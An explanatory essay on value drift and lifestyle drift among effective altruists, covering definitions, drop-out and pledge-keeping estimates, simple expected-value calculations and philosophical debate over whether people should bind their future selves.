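# Value drift in effective altruism: losing altruistic commitment and how to guard against it

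## What value drift and lifestyle drift mean

Effective altruism is a research field and a social movement whose members try to work out which ways of helping others do the most good for a given amount of money or effort. They then act on the answer, most often by giving to carefully chosen charities or by taking jobs that address large and neglected problems. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, says that tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries apply these ideas. One of its examples is insecticide-treated bednets, which can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average.

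Much of the good that effective altruists hope to do depends on their staying committed for a long time. A student who resolves to give away a tenth of every future salary, for example, has not given anything yet. "Value drift" is the movement's usual name for the weakening or loss of this resolve. "Lifestyle drift" means that someone still cares but now leads a life that makes it hard to act on their values.

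### Pledges, funds and careers

The 10% Pledge is a public promise to give at least 10% of one's income, until retirement, to whichever organisations can do the most good with it. Giving What We Can launched it in 2009, and by September 2026 its page *The 10% Pledge* listed 11,222 pledgers from 118 countries. People who want to try giving first can take a Trial Pledge, choosing their own percentage and a period of six months to five years. Neither pledge is legally binding. On its sign-up page, *Pledge to give*, the organisation explains that only the pledger's conscience enforces a pledge, and it offers a form for resigning.

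A donor-advised fund commits the donor much more firmly. The IRS, the US tax authority, describes it as an account that a charity maintains for a donor. Once the donor pays money in, the charity legally controls it. The donor can still advise on how to invest the money and which good causes should receive it, but cannot take it back.

Both of these are commitment devices, arrangements that a person makes now to remove a later choice or make a plan harder to abandon. The topic page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, applies the term to the 10% Pledge. The pledge is a fairly mild device, since a pledger who backs out suffers some embarrassment and perhaps some worry, but loses no money.

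80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, defines career capital in *Career capital* as the skills, connections, credentials and financial resources that can help a person have a bigger impact later. Earning to give means taking well-paid work to donate much of the income. Someone who spends years building career capital must then choose to use it for others, and someone who earns to give must choose whether to donate with every pay cheque.

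### The exchange of 2018

The current discussion began in April 2018 with Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift*, which described value drift as people becoming less motivated to do altruistic things over time. Savoie thought hardly anyone had studied it, so he went through the people he had met in his first year in the effective altruism movement and found that roughly half had drifted within five years.

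He did not count a change of cause as drift. Someone who gave 10% of their income to an AI research institute and then switched the same 10% to a malaria charity stayed in the same category. He looked for a change in the overall level of altruistic involvement, whether in money, in work, or in how far effective altruism shaped a person's big decisions.

So the definition was about motivation, but the count was of involvement, which can fall for other reasons. Denise Melchin pointed this out in a comment two days later, and Savoie replied by distinguishing two kinds of change. A "value change" is a change in someone's fundamental ethical views, such as coming to care more about people in one's own country than about people abroad. An "action change" is a change in what someone does about values that have stayed much the same. His example was a person who still thinks vegetarianism is good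 but now eats meat after moving somewhere that makes being vegetarian difficult. He had used "value drift" for both, partly because he expected value changes to lead to action changes.

Darius Meissner (2018) posted a longer answer on 8 May, *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift and lifestyle drift*. He took Savoie's numbers as a rough warning, listed precautions, and gave the two kinds of change separate names. The wording people now quote comes from his May 2019 revision of the post. That month he also answered a question on the forum, *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?*, by saying that how bad either kind of drift is depends on how one defines it.

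### Meissner's definitions

Meissner defines value drift as an internal change in a person's value system or motivation. He describes two forms, corresponding to the two letters of "EA". A person can lose the altruism, by no longer treating helping others as one of their life's priorities, or the effectiveness, by losing the motivation to work on the causes and methods that matter most. Someone who loses the effectiveness can still be generous. For example, they might stop comparing charities carefully but give the same amount to whichever ones collect at their door.

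Lifestyle drift is external. A person's circumstances change, making it harder for them to put their values into practice. Most of Meissner's examples involve spending money that would have gone to effective causes on something else, such as a bigger house, a fancier wedding, or more frequent or more expensive travel.

Both definitions cover only changes large enough to make a person lose "most of the expected altruistic value" of their life. A donor who goes from giving 50% to giving 40% has not drifted in this sense, and Savoie says he would not have noticed such a change. Someone who gives nothing in a bad year and then returns to normal would not count either.

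The condition also makes drift bad by definition, at least from an altruist's point of view. Other writers use the term more loosely. The EA Forum's *Value drift* topic page, for example, covers any change in the values of an individual or a community, and notes that the change can be desirable because people may grow wiser. Someone who comes to care about animals for the first time has undergone value drift in this broad sense, but not in Meissner's unless the new concern wrecks their ability to do good. Here "value drift" will normally mean a change away from effective altruism.

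In *A qualitative analysis of value drift in EA* (2020), Marisa Jurczyk tentatively believes that the phrase "value drift" began in AI safety discussions in the rationalist community, an online circle interested in better reasoning. She cites an early use in Vladimir Nesov's *Value Deathism* (2010), which is about the danger that future agents will have values unlike our own.

In her undergraduate thesis on value drift, Jurczyk separates "transformative" drift, in which a person gains or loses a value outright, from "hierarchical" drift, in which they keep all their values but rank them differently. Meissner's wording for his first form of loss, losing the altruism, covers both. A person who still cares about strangers has lost the altruism in his sense if helping them is no longer a priority, which can happen just because other things have moved above it.

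### Four cases

Four invented examples show how the definitions apply. Each person begins by giving 10% of their income to a charity that hands out bednets.

- **Nadia switches charities.** She reads about factory farming, decides that campaigning against it does at least as much good as bednets, and moves her whole donation there. This is neither kind of drift, because Meissner excludes a move to a cause that is equally or more effective. It would be different if she had merely grown bored with malaria and picked a cause that she herself believed to achieve far less. She would then have lost some of the effectiveness, and if the difference were big enough it would be value drift.
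- **Tom buys a larger house.** The mortgage absorbs what he used to give. He is sorry about this and means to start again, but the years go by and he doesn't. His values are what they were, so this is lifestyle drift. The house is not enough by itself, though. Had he bought it and gone on giving 10%, nothing would have drifted.
- **Priya stops caring.** Her salary, her rent and her friends are all the same as before. She cancels her donations because the welfare of people she will never meet no longer matters much to her. This is value drift of the plainest sort.
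- **Marcus leaves the community.** He stops going to meetings, no longer calls himself an effective altruist, and finds the online arguments tiresome. He still gives a tenth of his income to the charities that he thinks do the most good. Meissner's view is that leaving might not be value drift at all, so long as helping others effectively remains among a person's top priorities.

Marcus has not drifted, but Meissner is convinced that the community helps many of its members stay motivated. If Meissner is right, Marcus may now be more likely to drift.

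Whether illness counts as drift is harder to say. Suppose a researcher develops a painful condition in her hands and can work only half as much. Meissner's definition of lifestyle drift, read literally, includes her, since her circumstances have changed and her values have become harder to act on. Savoie would generally exclude such a person. In his reply to Melchin, he mentioned carpal tunnel syndrome and said he would not regard someone as having drifted if the obstacle plainly affected their capacity and they were otherwise working on the projects they would have wanted to work on anyway. His reading seems closer to what worries people, since the researcher has not lost her commitment.

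### When one kind becomes the other

Real cases are less clear-cut than Tom's and Priya's. When a reader asked why people had left, Savoie answered with the story of "Alice", a fictional composite of people he had known. Alice discovers effective altruism in her first year at college, joins the local group, takes the pledge, and spends a summer interning at an effective altruist organisation. The group declines while she is away. She then has a hard year of study and decides to put her degree ahead of reviving the group, thinking mainly of the good she can do in the long run. She meets a partner who does not share her interest in charity, and gradually stops reading about it.

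After graduating, Alice takes a job in consulting. She tells herself it will build career capital, though she also knows her boyfriend's family would approve of a more normal job. She spends her first pay cheques on moving out and uses the next few to build up six months' worth of savings. She always has some reason to put off donating. She ends up giving a little over 1% of her income, and thinks of effective altruism as something she did in college, like playing a sport.

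It is hard to say where in this story her values changed. The lost group, the difficult year, the new relationship and the cost of moving out all look like changes of circumstance. By the end, other identities matter more to her, which is a change of values on Meissner's account. Savoie observed that each of her choices made sense at the time, and that many even followed standard effective altruist advice.

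The story also doesn't follow the order Savoie had suggested, in which changed values lead to changed actions. Melchin thought people usually stop acting first, and then infer from their own behaviour that they no longer care so much. Meissner accepted that his two categories will often be hard to tell apart, because changes in lifestyle can cause changes in values and vice versa. The categories are more useful for describing what has happened to someone at a given moment than for explaining how it happened.

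### Potential and expected value

In the 2019 revision, Meissner also added an argument for taking drift seriously. Most people in the movement are young and will probably be most productive in their forties, once they have expertise and seniority, so most of the good they could do lies decades ahead. The potential altruistic value of a person's life is all the good they could do. The expected value allows for the chance that they will stop caring, or stop acting, before then. If drift is common, it reduces the expected value of the distant years the most, and the bulk of what one can realistically expect from a person shifts towards the near and middle term.

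Let *v*(*t*) be the good a person would do in year *t* if still committed, and *s*(*t*) the probability that they are still committed that year. The potential value of their career is the sum of *v*(*t*) over all its years, and its expected value is the sum of *s*(*t*) × *v*(*t*) over the same years.

In a hypothetical 30-year career, someone does 1 unit of good a year for the first ten years and 5 units a year for the next twenty, for a potential value of 110 units. Every year, including the first, carries the same risk that they permanently drop out before doing that year's share. The risks in the table illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

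| Yearly risk of dropping out | Expected value | Share from the first ten years | Chance of still being committed after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 110 units | 9% | 100% |
| 5% | 44 units | 17% | 66% |
| 10% | 20 units | 30% | 43% |

Even a yearly risk of 5% removes well over half of the total. The last column is relevant to a plan Savoie had in mind, to build career capital for eight years and then move into an altruistic job. If drift is rare, nearly everyone who starts such a plan will reach the altruistic job. At a risk of 10% a year, fewer than half will. At that rate, a modest job at a charity looks better by comparison because it does some good from the first month, even if it builds skills and credentials more slowly.

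Meissner thought that losing his altruistic motivation, or giving up much of what he could do for others, would be "a small moral tragedy" from the standpoint of his present self. He also thought it reasonable for people in the movement to want their future selves to keep the basic commitment.

The calculations above simplify in several ways. They treat the risk of dropping out as constant, though it may well fall the longer a person has been involved. They also assume that people who drop out never come back and do no further good. Someone who went from giving half of their income to giving a tenth would therefore count as contributing nothing, even though a tenth is all that the 10% Pledge requires.

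## Estimating how likely a person is to drift

The yearly risks of 5% and 10% in the earlier arithmetic were made up. Real estimates range from about 2% a year, for people whose friends and colleagues are mostly effective altruists, to about 15%. Much of the difference comes from who was in each sample and what counted as leaving.

### The early counts

Savoie counted 38 of his early acquaintances. He included someone only if they had called themselves an effective altruist for at least six months, had acted on it (by taking the pledge or running a local group, for example), and had stayed close enough for him to know what became of them. He sorted them by how much of their life altruism took up. A "50% donor" might give away half of their income, or might work long hours at an effective altruist organisation and make most big decisions with that work in mind. A "10% donor" treated altruism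 as one consideration among several.

After five years, 9 of the 16 "50% donors" and 8 of the 22 "10% donors" had kept their level, and nobody had moved up. The other 21 of the 38 had scaled back, but not all of them had left. When a reader asked how many of the "50% donors" had only dropped to 10%, Savoie took a quick look and estimated about three quarters of the 7 who had moved. That would mean only about 2 of the 16 left altogether.

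Savoie worried that his figures were too optimistic, since he tends to befriend dedicated people and lose touch with those who leave. He also did all the sorting himself. A sample of 16 people is so small that if 7 scale back, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

In 2020 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reviewed six sets of data. He estimated a drop-out rate, the share of people who both stop engaging with the community and stop doing work it considers high-impact, and avoided the question of what value drift is. His most useful sample was the attendance list from a 2014 weekend retreat run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that runs conferences and supports local groups. Todd and his colleagues judged the 69 attendees from what they knew of them, and checked their organisation's records in doubtful cases. They counted people as still involved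 if they were doing at least as much as keeping the 10% Pledge.

About 10 of the 69 people (14%) had dropped out after six years. None of the 14 staff had, and only 1 of the 24 speakers had. Excluding the speakers, the rate was 20%.

None of the 14 staff dropped out, but with so few people, that could happen even if the true six-year drop-out rate were as high as 23%. The measure is also somewhat circular, because a job at an effective altruist organisation counts as staying involved, even for someone who has stopped caring but likes the work. By 2020, 20 of the 24 speakers had such jobs.

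Todd got a wider and less committed sample from the EA Survey, a questionnaire open to anyone in the movement. About 1,500 people took it in 2014. In 2018, 885 respondents said they had joined by 2014, which suggests that about 40% had left in four years. This method compares the sizes of two groups rather than tracking individuals, so it can err in both directions. It overstates drop-out when people who still give a tenth of their income stop taking the survey, and understates it when people who had joined by 2014 but skipped that year's survey take the 2018 one. When the survey's analysts tried matching people by email address, only about 16% seemed to remain after four or five years, but some of the others may have just changed their email address.

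Todd then estimated what share of people reduce their involvement over five years, though he said his estimates were not especially robust. He guessed 10% for people who are highly engaged, enthusiastic and socially integrated, meaning that their friends and colleagues belong to the community. He thought this group had about 500 people. He guessed 20% for the 2,000 or so most engaged people, 30% for keen people without much social integration, and 40% for pledgers with little other involvement.

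He also expected the risk to fall with time, with drop-out in years five to ten only 50–75% as high as in the first five. In his example for the most engaged people, 10% leave in the first five years, 7% of the rest in the next five, and 15% of those remaining over the following twenty. The chance of lasting all thirty years is 0.90 × 0.93 × 0.85, or about 71%.

A later check roughly matched his numbers. Losing 20% in five years means keeping 95.6% each year. *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* (West, 2021) found that 95.3% of people who had attended an online conference and said they worked for effective altruist organisations were still engaged by at least one measure. Of everyone who had engaged with one of the Centre's projects in 2020, only 50–70% had done so again by July 2021. However, West matched people mostly by email address, and someone can miss a conference without losing their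 values.

*Retention in EA* compares Todd's 20% with five-year drop-out rates from other movements, which were 54% for highly involved members of Southern Baptist megachurch youth ministries and 15–51% for activists who signed up for Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. "Dropping out" means something different in each case, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it makes 20% look believable.

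### After the FTX collapse

Todd assumed that the community would continue in something like its current form. He also noted that it had not yet been through a major public scandal, and that people might leave in bursts when one came. Such a scandal came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. A jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been one of the movement's largest donors and its most famous example of earning to give.

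Sleegers and Moss (2023) report in *EA Survey 2022* that satisfaction was slightly lower after the collapse, but 84.1% of respondents thought it likely that they would still be involved in three years. In the 2024 survey, the figure was 85.9%.

*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reports a survey of 398 people, conducted around the start of 2024, that also asked about behaviour. Compared with a year earlier, 39% were less engaged and 29% were more engaged. Almost a third had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. Only 4.3% had stopped working on any effective altruist project, and 2.5% had stopped donating. Most of the change was therefore people dropping the label while still supporting the projects or ideas, which neither Meissner nor Todd would count as a loss.

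Community surveys miss people who have walked away. Moss and colleagues acknowledge this, and they recruited mainly by emailing people who had taken an earlier survey and agreed to be contacted again. The Centre for Effective Altruism has reported that engagement with its programmes fell moderately during 2023 and 2024 and then grew by 20–25% in a year. That growth is encouraging about the size of the movement, but it doesn't show how quickly old members are leaving, since a group can grow even while losing many of them. Repeating Todd's exercise with an attendance list from early 2022 would be far more informative.

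### What the pledge records show

Giving What We Can has a list of everyone who took its pledge, including those who have since lost interest. In 2014 it estimated that around 5–6% of pledgers left or went silent each year.

Wildeford (2019), in *EA Survey 2018 Series*, found much less encouraging results. Among pledgers who took the survey, were not students and earned more than $10,000, 62% reported giving at least 10% of their income in 2015, 54% in 2016 and 52% in 2017. Averaging each person's giving over 2015 and 2016, to allow for people who make two years of donations in one, raised the share to 69%.

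Commenters offered more innocent explanations. The British tax year runs from April to April, so a steady donor can appear to give 8% in one calendar year and 13% in the next, and some pledgers reasonably calculate their donations from their income after tax. One commenter's best guess was that 73% were keeping the pledge, with a range from 45% to 88%. But Wildeford calculated that about 22% had given no more than 5% of their income in 2017, a shortfall too large for these tax differences to explain. Jeff Kaufman objected that the survey would instead understate drift, because most people who had pledged and then drifted away would not have taken it. He suggested picking 25 pledgers at random and tracking them down by letter, by phone or through a friend.

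Recordings don't depend on who takes a survey. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, fitted a curve to ten years of them, where *P*(*t*) is the share of pledgers who record any donation *t* years after pledging:

*P*(*t*) = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^*t*

The first term is a floor that the share approaches but never goes below. The second term shrinks by 48% every year. At the start, the two add up to 59%. After one year, the second term has shrunk to 16.4%, for a total of 44%. The total falls to 36% after two years and 29% after five, which is close to the floor.

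Recording donations is optional, so this figure shouldn't be read as a drift rate. About 41% of pledgers record nothing even in their first year, and presumably few of them lost their values within months of making a public lifelong pledge. In comments on *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*, a post charting an earlier version of these data, several pledgers said that they kept giving but didn't bother to record it, and one had barely recorded anything in ten years of keeping the pledge.

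The records can also understate drift. Until recently, a recurring donation that a pledger had reported would repeat in the records until the pledger ended it, so some people who have stopped giving may still look like donors. Whitfield also assumes that the floor will hold for 35 years, based on only ten years of data, whereas the earlier charts showed recording still falling by roughly 2–6% a year after the first steep drop.

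Whitfield first surveyed a sample of pledgers about their 2023 donations. Only about 10% of those with no recorded donations replied, and 28 of the 48 who did had given. Their average unrecorded giving was about $4,500. If all of the roughly 5,300 pledgers with no recorded donations had given that much, Giving What We Can would have missed almost $25 million in one year, which its researchers did not believe.

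So they did roughly what Kaufman had suggested. They wrote to 50 silent pledgers who had not answered the first survey, then followed up with 25 of them on LinkedIn. Six gave a figure for their 2023 donations to highly effective charities, and all six said zero. Two more said they had donated but gave no amount, and one of these was unsure how much had gone to highly effective charities.

From this Whitfield infers that only about 40% of pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023. About 35% of those who had pledged before that year recorded a donation. If silent pledgers gave only when they were among the 10% who answered the first survey and said so, that is about 5% of the silent group, which adds 3 or 4 percentage points. (The evaluation's next paragraph refers to 40% of pledgers who may *not* be giving, which is a slip. By its own arithmetic the non-givers are about 60%.)

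Six answers are too few for a firm estimate. The 95% confidence interval allows for up to 46% of such people having given, in which case about two thirds of all pledgers would have donated. Whitfield thinks the true figure is much nearer the low end, because anyone who had donated would have been happier to reply, and that seems right. But giving nothing in 2023 doesn't necessarily mean a person has drifted, since most of the people who answered the follow-up either meant to give in future or said they had no income. People who did give may also have given less than 10%.

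In the newest evidence, *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, Whitfield (2026) reports that pledgers stop giving sooner than the previous evaluation had estimated, but that those who continue give more over time. The summary doesn't include a rate for the faster drop-off. The two changes seem to roughly offset each other, because the average new pledger is still expected to donate about $100,000 over their lifetime. That is reassuring for a charity that relies on the donations, but the faster drop-off matters more to new pledgers wondering about their own future, since they don't yet know whether they will keep giving.

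### Why feeling sure is weak evidence

Nearly everyone who takes a lifelong pledge expects to keep it. Savoie talked to many of the people in his sample, and most, including those who later drifted, had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic in the long term.

Confidence would help predict who stays committed only if the people who stay were noticeably more confident at the start than those who drift. Suppose 95% of those who will stay feel sure of themselves, and so do 90% of those who will drift. If half of all people drift, learning that someone feels sure raises their estimated chance of staying from 50% to 51%.

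*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) describes studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The paper compares, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the reports of 40-year-olds. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. They seemed to think they had changed a lot already but had more or less finished changing.

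One objection is that people may exaggerate how much they used to differ. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing their personality results with a study that had tested the same adults twice, about ten years apart, but this check did not cover values. A second, statistical objection is that predicting no change can be sensible when change could go either way. Someone who might become either more or less generous, and has no idea which, should give their present level as the best single guess, even though they would be very surprised to stay exactly the same.

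This second objection is weaker for committed altruists. Someone who gives away half their income has a lot of room to become less committed and little room to become more so, and all the changes in Savoie's sample were towards less commitment. Such a person should expect to be somewhat less committed in ten years than they are now. The record of people in a similar position is a better starting point for that estimate than how sure they feel.

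### Eight years of career capital

Suppose a graduate can take an altruistic job now, or spend eight years in consulting and then take a better altruistic job for the same length of time. If she drifts during the eight years, she never takes the later job. Let *p* be the chance that she is still committed after eight years. The two plans have equal expected value when the later job is worth 1/*p* times as much as the one she could take now.

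Eight years is 1.6 periods of five years. If 10% of people like her drift every five years, *p* is 0.9^1.6, or about 84%, and the later job must be about 1.2 times as valuable. If 50% drift, *p* is about 33% and the job must be about 3 times as valuable. The same sum works for each of Todd's groups:

| Who she resembles | Five-year risk | Still committed after eight years | Later job must be worth |
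|---|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged and socially integrated (Todd) | 10% | 84% | 1.2 times |
| The 2,000 most engaged (Todd) | 20% | 70% | 1.4 times |
| Keen but not socially integrated (Todd) | 30% | 57% | 1.8 times |
| Pledgers with little other involvement (Todd) | 40% | 44% | 2.3 times |
| Savoie's acquaintances | about 50% | 33% | 3 times |

The bottom rows probably overstate the loss from drift. If the risk falls after the first five years, as Todd expects, someone drifting at Savoie's rate would have roughly a 40% chance of still being committed, and the later job would need to be only about 2.5 times as valuable. Most of Savoie's "50% donors" who drifted also kept doing something. If people who scale back still do a fifth as much good, the 3 in the last row falls to about 2.2.

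The top row is too favourable to waiting if taking the job now would mean eight extra years of altruistic work. Over a 40-year career with no risk of drift, the later work would have to be 1.25 times as valuable per year to make up for the late start. A 10% risk of drifting within five years raises that only to about 1.4, and a 50% risk raises it to about 3.1. For someone at low risk, the years spent waiting therefore matter more than the danger of drifting.

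Choosing a row is also hard because the plan itself may change which one applies. A student with a busy local group and effective altruist flatmates may belong in the top row today, but after two years at a consulting firm in another city she may belong in the third. The job at the end would then have to be 1.8 times as valuable instead of 1.2 times. How much this should worry her depends on whether having friends in the community keeps people committed or whether committed people simply make more friends there. These counts are not enough to determine which is true.

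## Deciding which changes to guard against

The drop-out figures count everyone who leaves as a loss, including any who thought hard about what they owe strangers and decided they had been wrong. Those people would consider it a mistake to have been held to their old plans, and others might agree. So a person needs to know which changes they want to prevent before choosing safeguards. People in the movement disagree about this, and some would say that no changes should be prevented.

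### Corruption or a change of mind

A person can want their future self to stay committed, as Meissner does, without believing their present values can't be wrong. Someone who wants fewer children to die of malaria in 2045 has a reason to want their future self to be donating then, whatever that self feels about malaria.

The forum user Larks, answering the question *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?*, gave a reason to distrust the change itself. A person might notice that two of their values conflict and, after much thought, put one first. But values can also change because of a head injury, years of propaganda that wear a person down, or a half-conscious sense that an opinion carries high status and is convenient to adopt. Larks thinks careful reflection is rarely the cause, and that most changes that look like reflection come from propaganda or status.

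Larks offered no evidence about how common each cause is. The same suspicion also applies to joining the movement. A student who takes up effective altruism in the same term as all her new friends has also adopted an opinion that carries status among the people around her. Another forum user pointed out that everyone who joins has drifted away from some earlier values.

One commenter found most talk of discouraging drift distasteful. They saw no reason to think their future values would be worse than their present ones, so they didn't want to restrict their future self's options. A reader suggested that those values might be worse because people become less open-minded as they age. The commenter replied that exploring less with age is healthy, and that it was ironic to use older people's closed minds as an argument for committing to one social movement for life.

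The forum user kbog gave a different reason for expecting the change to be for the worse. Anything extreme tends to become more ordinary (regression to the mean), so people who care about distant strangers far more than most will probably move towards the average if their values change at random. This is a good argument about the direction of change, but that direction is bad only if caring unusually much is better than caring the usual amount, which kbog believes and a critic of the movement might not.

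Gordon Worley's *Let Values Drift* (2019) is the most opposed to guarding against drift. Worley says that conditions in people's lives caused them to value effective altruism, and he accepts that they may stop if those conditions change. He argues that most readers would be troubled by racists arranging incentives to keep one another racist despite contrary evidence, and should be equally troubled when effective altruists do the same. He attributes worries about drift at least partly to attachment to one's present values and fear of change. In later comments, he said people seem to be afraid that they will learn more and decide they were wrong, which he thinks would be a good thing.

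On LessWrong, the rationalist community's main forum, a reader replied to Worley that every value a person holds has a cause in their life, including their objection to murder. If having a cause made a value not worth preserving, no value would be. The reader added that any argument for giving up a value has to appeal to some other value, and that Worley had not said which one he was relying on. Worley answered that he was describing how minds work, not telling anyone what to do, though he also said that he wouldn't consider any value worth preserving against drift.

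The reply works against the claim about causes, but not against the comparison with racists or the worry about learning, because neither of those depends on where values come from. Worley's complaint is fair when someone avoids reading critics of effective altruism to stay committed, even if all of that person's values are worth keeping.

But a lot of drift doesn't seem to involve learning anything. One of Worley's readers worried that living in the San Francisco Bay Area was making them care less about extreme inequality. They saw it so often that it had stopped frustrating them, though they hadn't come across any new argument or fact. Worley said the reader's circumstances had changed but their values probably hadn't, since they were still worried. The reader asked whether someone who feels concern for distant people but stops donating to help them still values them as much as before.

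How much to resist change therefore depends mainly on how often people who drift have learned something, which nobody has measured. Meissner noticed that many of the reasons for drifting in Savoie's sample were circumstantial, such as moving to a city without a supportive community, starting work, or finding a partner outside the movement. This somewhat supports Larks's view, at least for people who leave quietly.

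### Objections to the word "drift"

If most of the causes are circumstantial, it isn't obvious that people's values changed. Denise Melchin, who had made this objection to Savoie's count, had seen her own values misjudged. After she had a baby, effective altruists around her kept wrongly assuming that she no longer cared about having a high impact and might want to be a stay-at-home parent. Nobody asked the baby's father, also an effective altruist, whether he wanted to stay at home. Melchin feared that the assumption could be self-fulfilling, because people often share opportunities informally and don't bother telling someone they think has lost interest.

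A commenter on Meissner's post suggested that most apparent drifters want the same things they always wanted, including belonging and status. At university, altruism might win them friends and respect, whereas at a law firm a nice flat might do so. On this account, drifters haven't been corrupted, and they haven't changed their minds much either. The commenter concluded that people should look for situations in which helping others also meets these needs, rather than try to override them. This explanation is plausible for Alice, the composite drifter in Savoie's post, but less so for someone who keeps giving for years with no one watching.

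Another forum post, from 2020, criticized the term more broadly. Its author objected that effective altruists use "drift" only for movement away from effective altruism, never for becoming more altruistic or swapping one selfish value for another. The author also argued that they confuse leaving a group with losing a value. A person might leave because their chosen cause has its own community, or stop donating because they took a pay cut to do more useful work.

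Michael Aird defended the usage in the comments. He thought it natural for discussions about effective altruists to focus on changes that would make them do less good. He also cared less about altruism in general than about altruism combined with effectiveness. He would rather someone gave 5% of their income to one of the movement's own funds than 10% to a guide dog charity, even if the second donor were more altruistic. He thought it was still worth tracking whether people leave the community, even though leaving is different from a change in values, because being involved probably helps many people keep their values and act on them well. But he agreed that writers should often say "drop-out rate" instead, and should explain what they mean when they do say "value drift".

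They also argued about whether the word "drift" discourages reflection. The critic thought it suggests a change outside one's control, so applying it to someone who changed their mind after careful thought could put others off doing the same. Aird suggested "value shift" or "value change" as neutral alternatives. The critic's argument is stronger, because "drift" is a poor name for a deliberate change, even if it is a reasonable one for what happened to the reader in the Bay Area.

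The movement's values can also change while a member's stay the same. *The EA movement's values are drifting. You're allowed to stay* describes research interviews in which a couple of members said this might make them leave. If someone joined to fund well-tested health programmes and left when the people around her turned to long-shot projects, measuring drift by attendance would count her as having drifted, even though her values might not have changed.

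### Reordering values and losing them

Jurczyk describes what has changed more precisely by distinguishing hierarchical drift, which reorders a person's values, from transformative drift, which adds or removes one. She also separates abstract values, such as happiness or the absence of suffering, from concrete ones, such as animal welfare or global health. Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of change, shown here with invented examples.

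| | The value moves in the ranking | The person gains or loses the value |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Omar still minds about suffering, but now puts his own comfort first | Omar no longer minds whether strangers suffer |
| Concrete | Omar still cares about global health, but now puts animal welfare first | Omar stops caring about global health and takes up preventing nuclear war |

Changes in the bottom row are often harmless or even useful. Half of the 18 effective altruists Jurczyk interviewed had switched causes. She also cites *Some Do Care*, Anne Colby and William Damon's study of people they considered moral exemplars. These people kept the general aim of helping others for a long time, but their ideas about how to help changed. Jurczyk suspects that people who can't change their concrete values are more likely to give up when their first approach fails or the movement's priorities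 change. Her sample was too small and too committed to test this.

The table doesn't resolve every case, because Jurczyk counts effective altruism itself as a concrete value. Someone could lose that value, still sincerely wish to reduce suffering, and end up donating to guide dogs, like the donor in Aird's example. Whether to guard against that change depends on how much one thinks comparing charities matters.

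Reordering is also harder to judge than outright loss. One of Jurczyk's interviewees said they had experienced value drift and thought it was good. They felt they had come to value their health and sanity a lot more, rather than effective altruism less, partly because it is very hard to get anything done without looking after oneself. Their younger self could have accepted that reason without any change in values, because it concerns means. If they also came to want health for its own sake, they did reorder their values, but a person who burns out at 26 may do less good than one who works moderately until 60. Preventing all reordering would have blocked a change that both their younger and older selves had reason to want.

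### The younger self's authority

The forum critic who disliked the word "drift" still feared losing their values, because they identified with them and the loss would feel like a series of small deaths. Another user thought changing values was more like planning to go to the gym and ending up on the sofa, since you are still the same person who wanted to go.

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a man who takes the first view. The man is a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should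 think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only "his corrupted later self". In middle age he does lose his ideals, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

Normally the person who received a promise can cancel it. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to ignore any later order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions when something clouds a person's judgement, as when a smoker who made a friend promise not to give him cigarettes pleads for one. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly, so his wife can consider herself still bound only if he is, in some sense, not the man she promised. Parfit's theory of personal identity allows for this. He argues that what matters is how strongly memories, character and intentions connect a person at one time with a person at another, and these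 connections can weaken. She might therefore plausibly see the young man as an earlier self who is no longer there to release her.

Simon Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replied that this argument undermines itself, because on Parfit's account one self's promises cannot bind another. If the middle-aged landowner is someone else, the young man had no right to sign away that person's inheritance, and if they are the same person, he can release his wife from her promise. Beck also noted that twenty years would have changed the wife too, so she may no longer be bound by what her younger self promised. The husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories and character traits, which should leave him at least some say.

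Beck's objection is strong against anyone who claims full authority over their future self, but it applies more to some commitments than to others. The Russian gave away land he didn't yet own. A donor who gives away last year's salary is giving money she already owns, and her older self has no claim on it. A promise to give away a tenth of every future salary is much closer to what the Russian did.

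Christine Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), also a response to Parfit, suggests that how someone changed matters more than how much. She argues that a person can change drastically and remain the same person if the change comes from their own choices, or from reactions for which they are responsible. She contrasts this with change imposed by wholly external forces. On this view, the Russian's wife should ask whether he reasoned his way out of his ideals or just lost them over twenty years of dining with landowners. Korsgaard leaves open what to think of someone changed by tragedy or trauma, and the dinners are similarly hard to classify because nobody forced him to attend.

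### A list of acceptable reasons

Meissner's precautions include writing a letter to one's future self. The letter can describe the writer's motivation and list the kinds of value change the writer would accept, so that the older self finds it harder to rationalise drift. Meissner would accept changes that come from being better informed, for instance about moral philosophy, and more rational overall, but not purely circumstantial ones.

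A person who notices their commitment weakening could take out the list and ask four questions:

1. What do I know now that I didn't know when I wrote this?
2. Is my reason on the list, or would I have added it if someone had suggested it then?
3. Does the reason justify a change this large, lasting this long?
4. Would I still find it convincing if I were living among the people I knew then?

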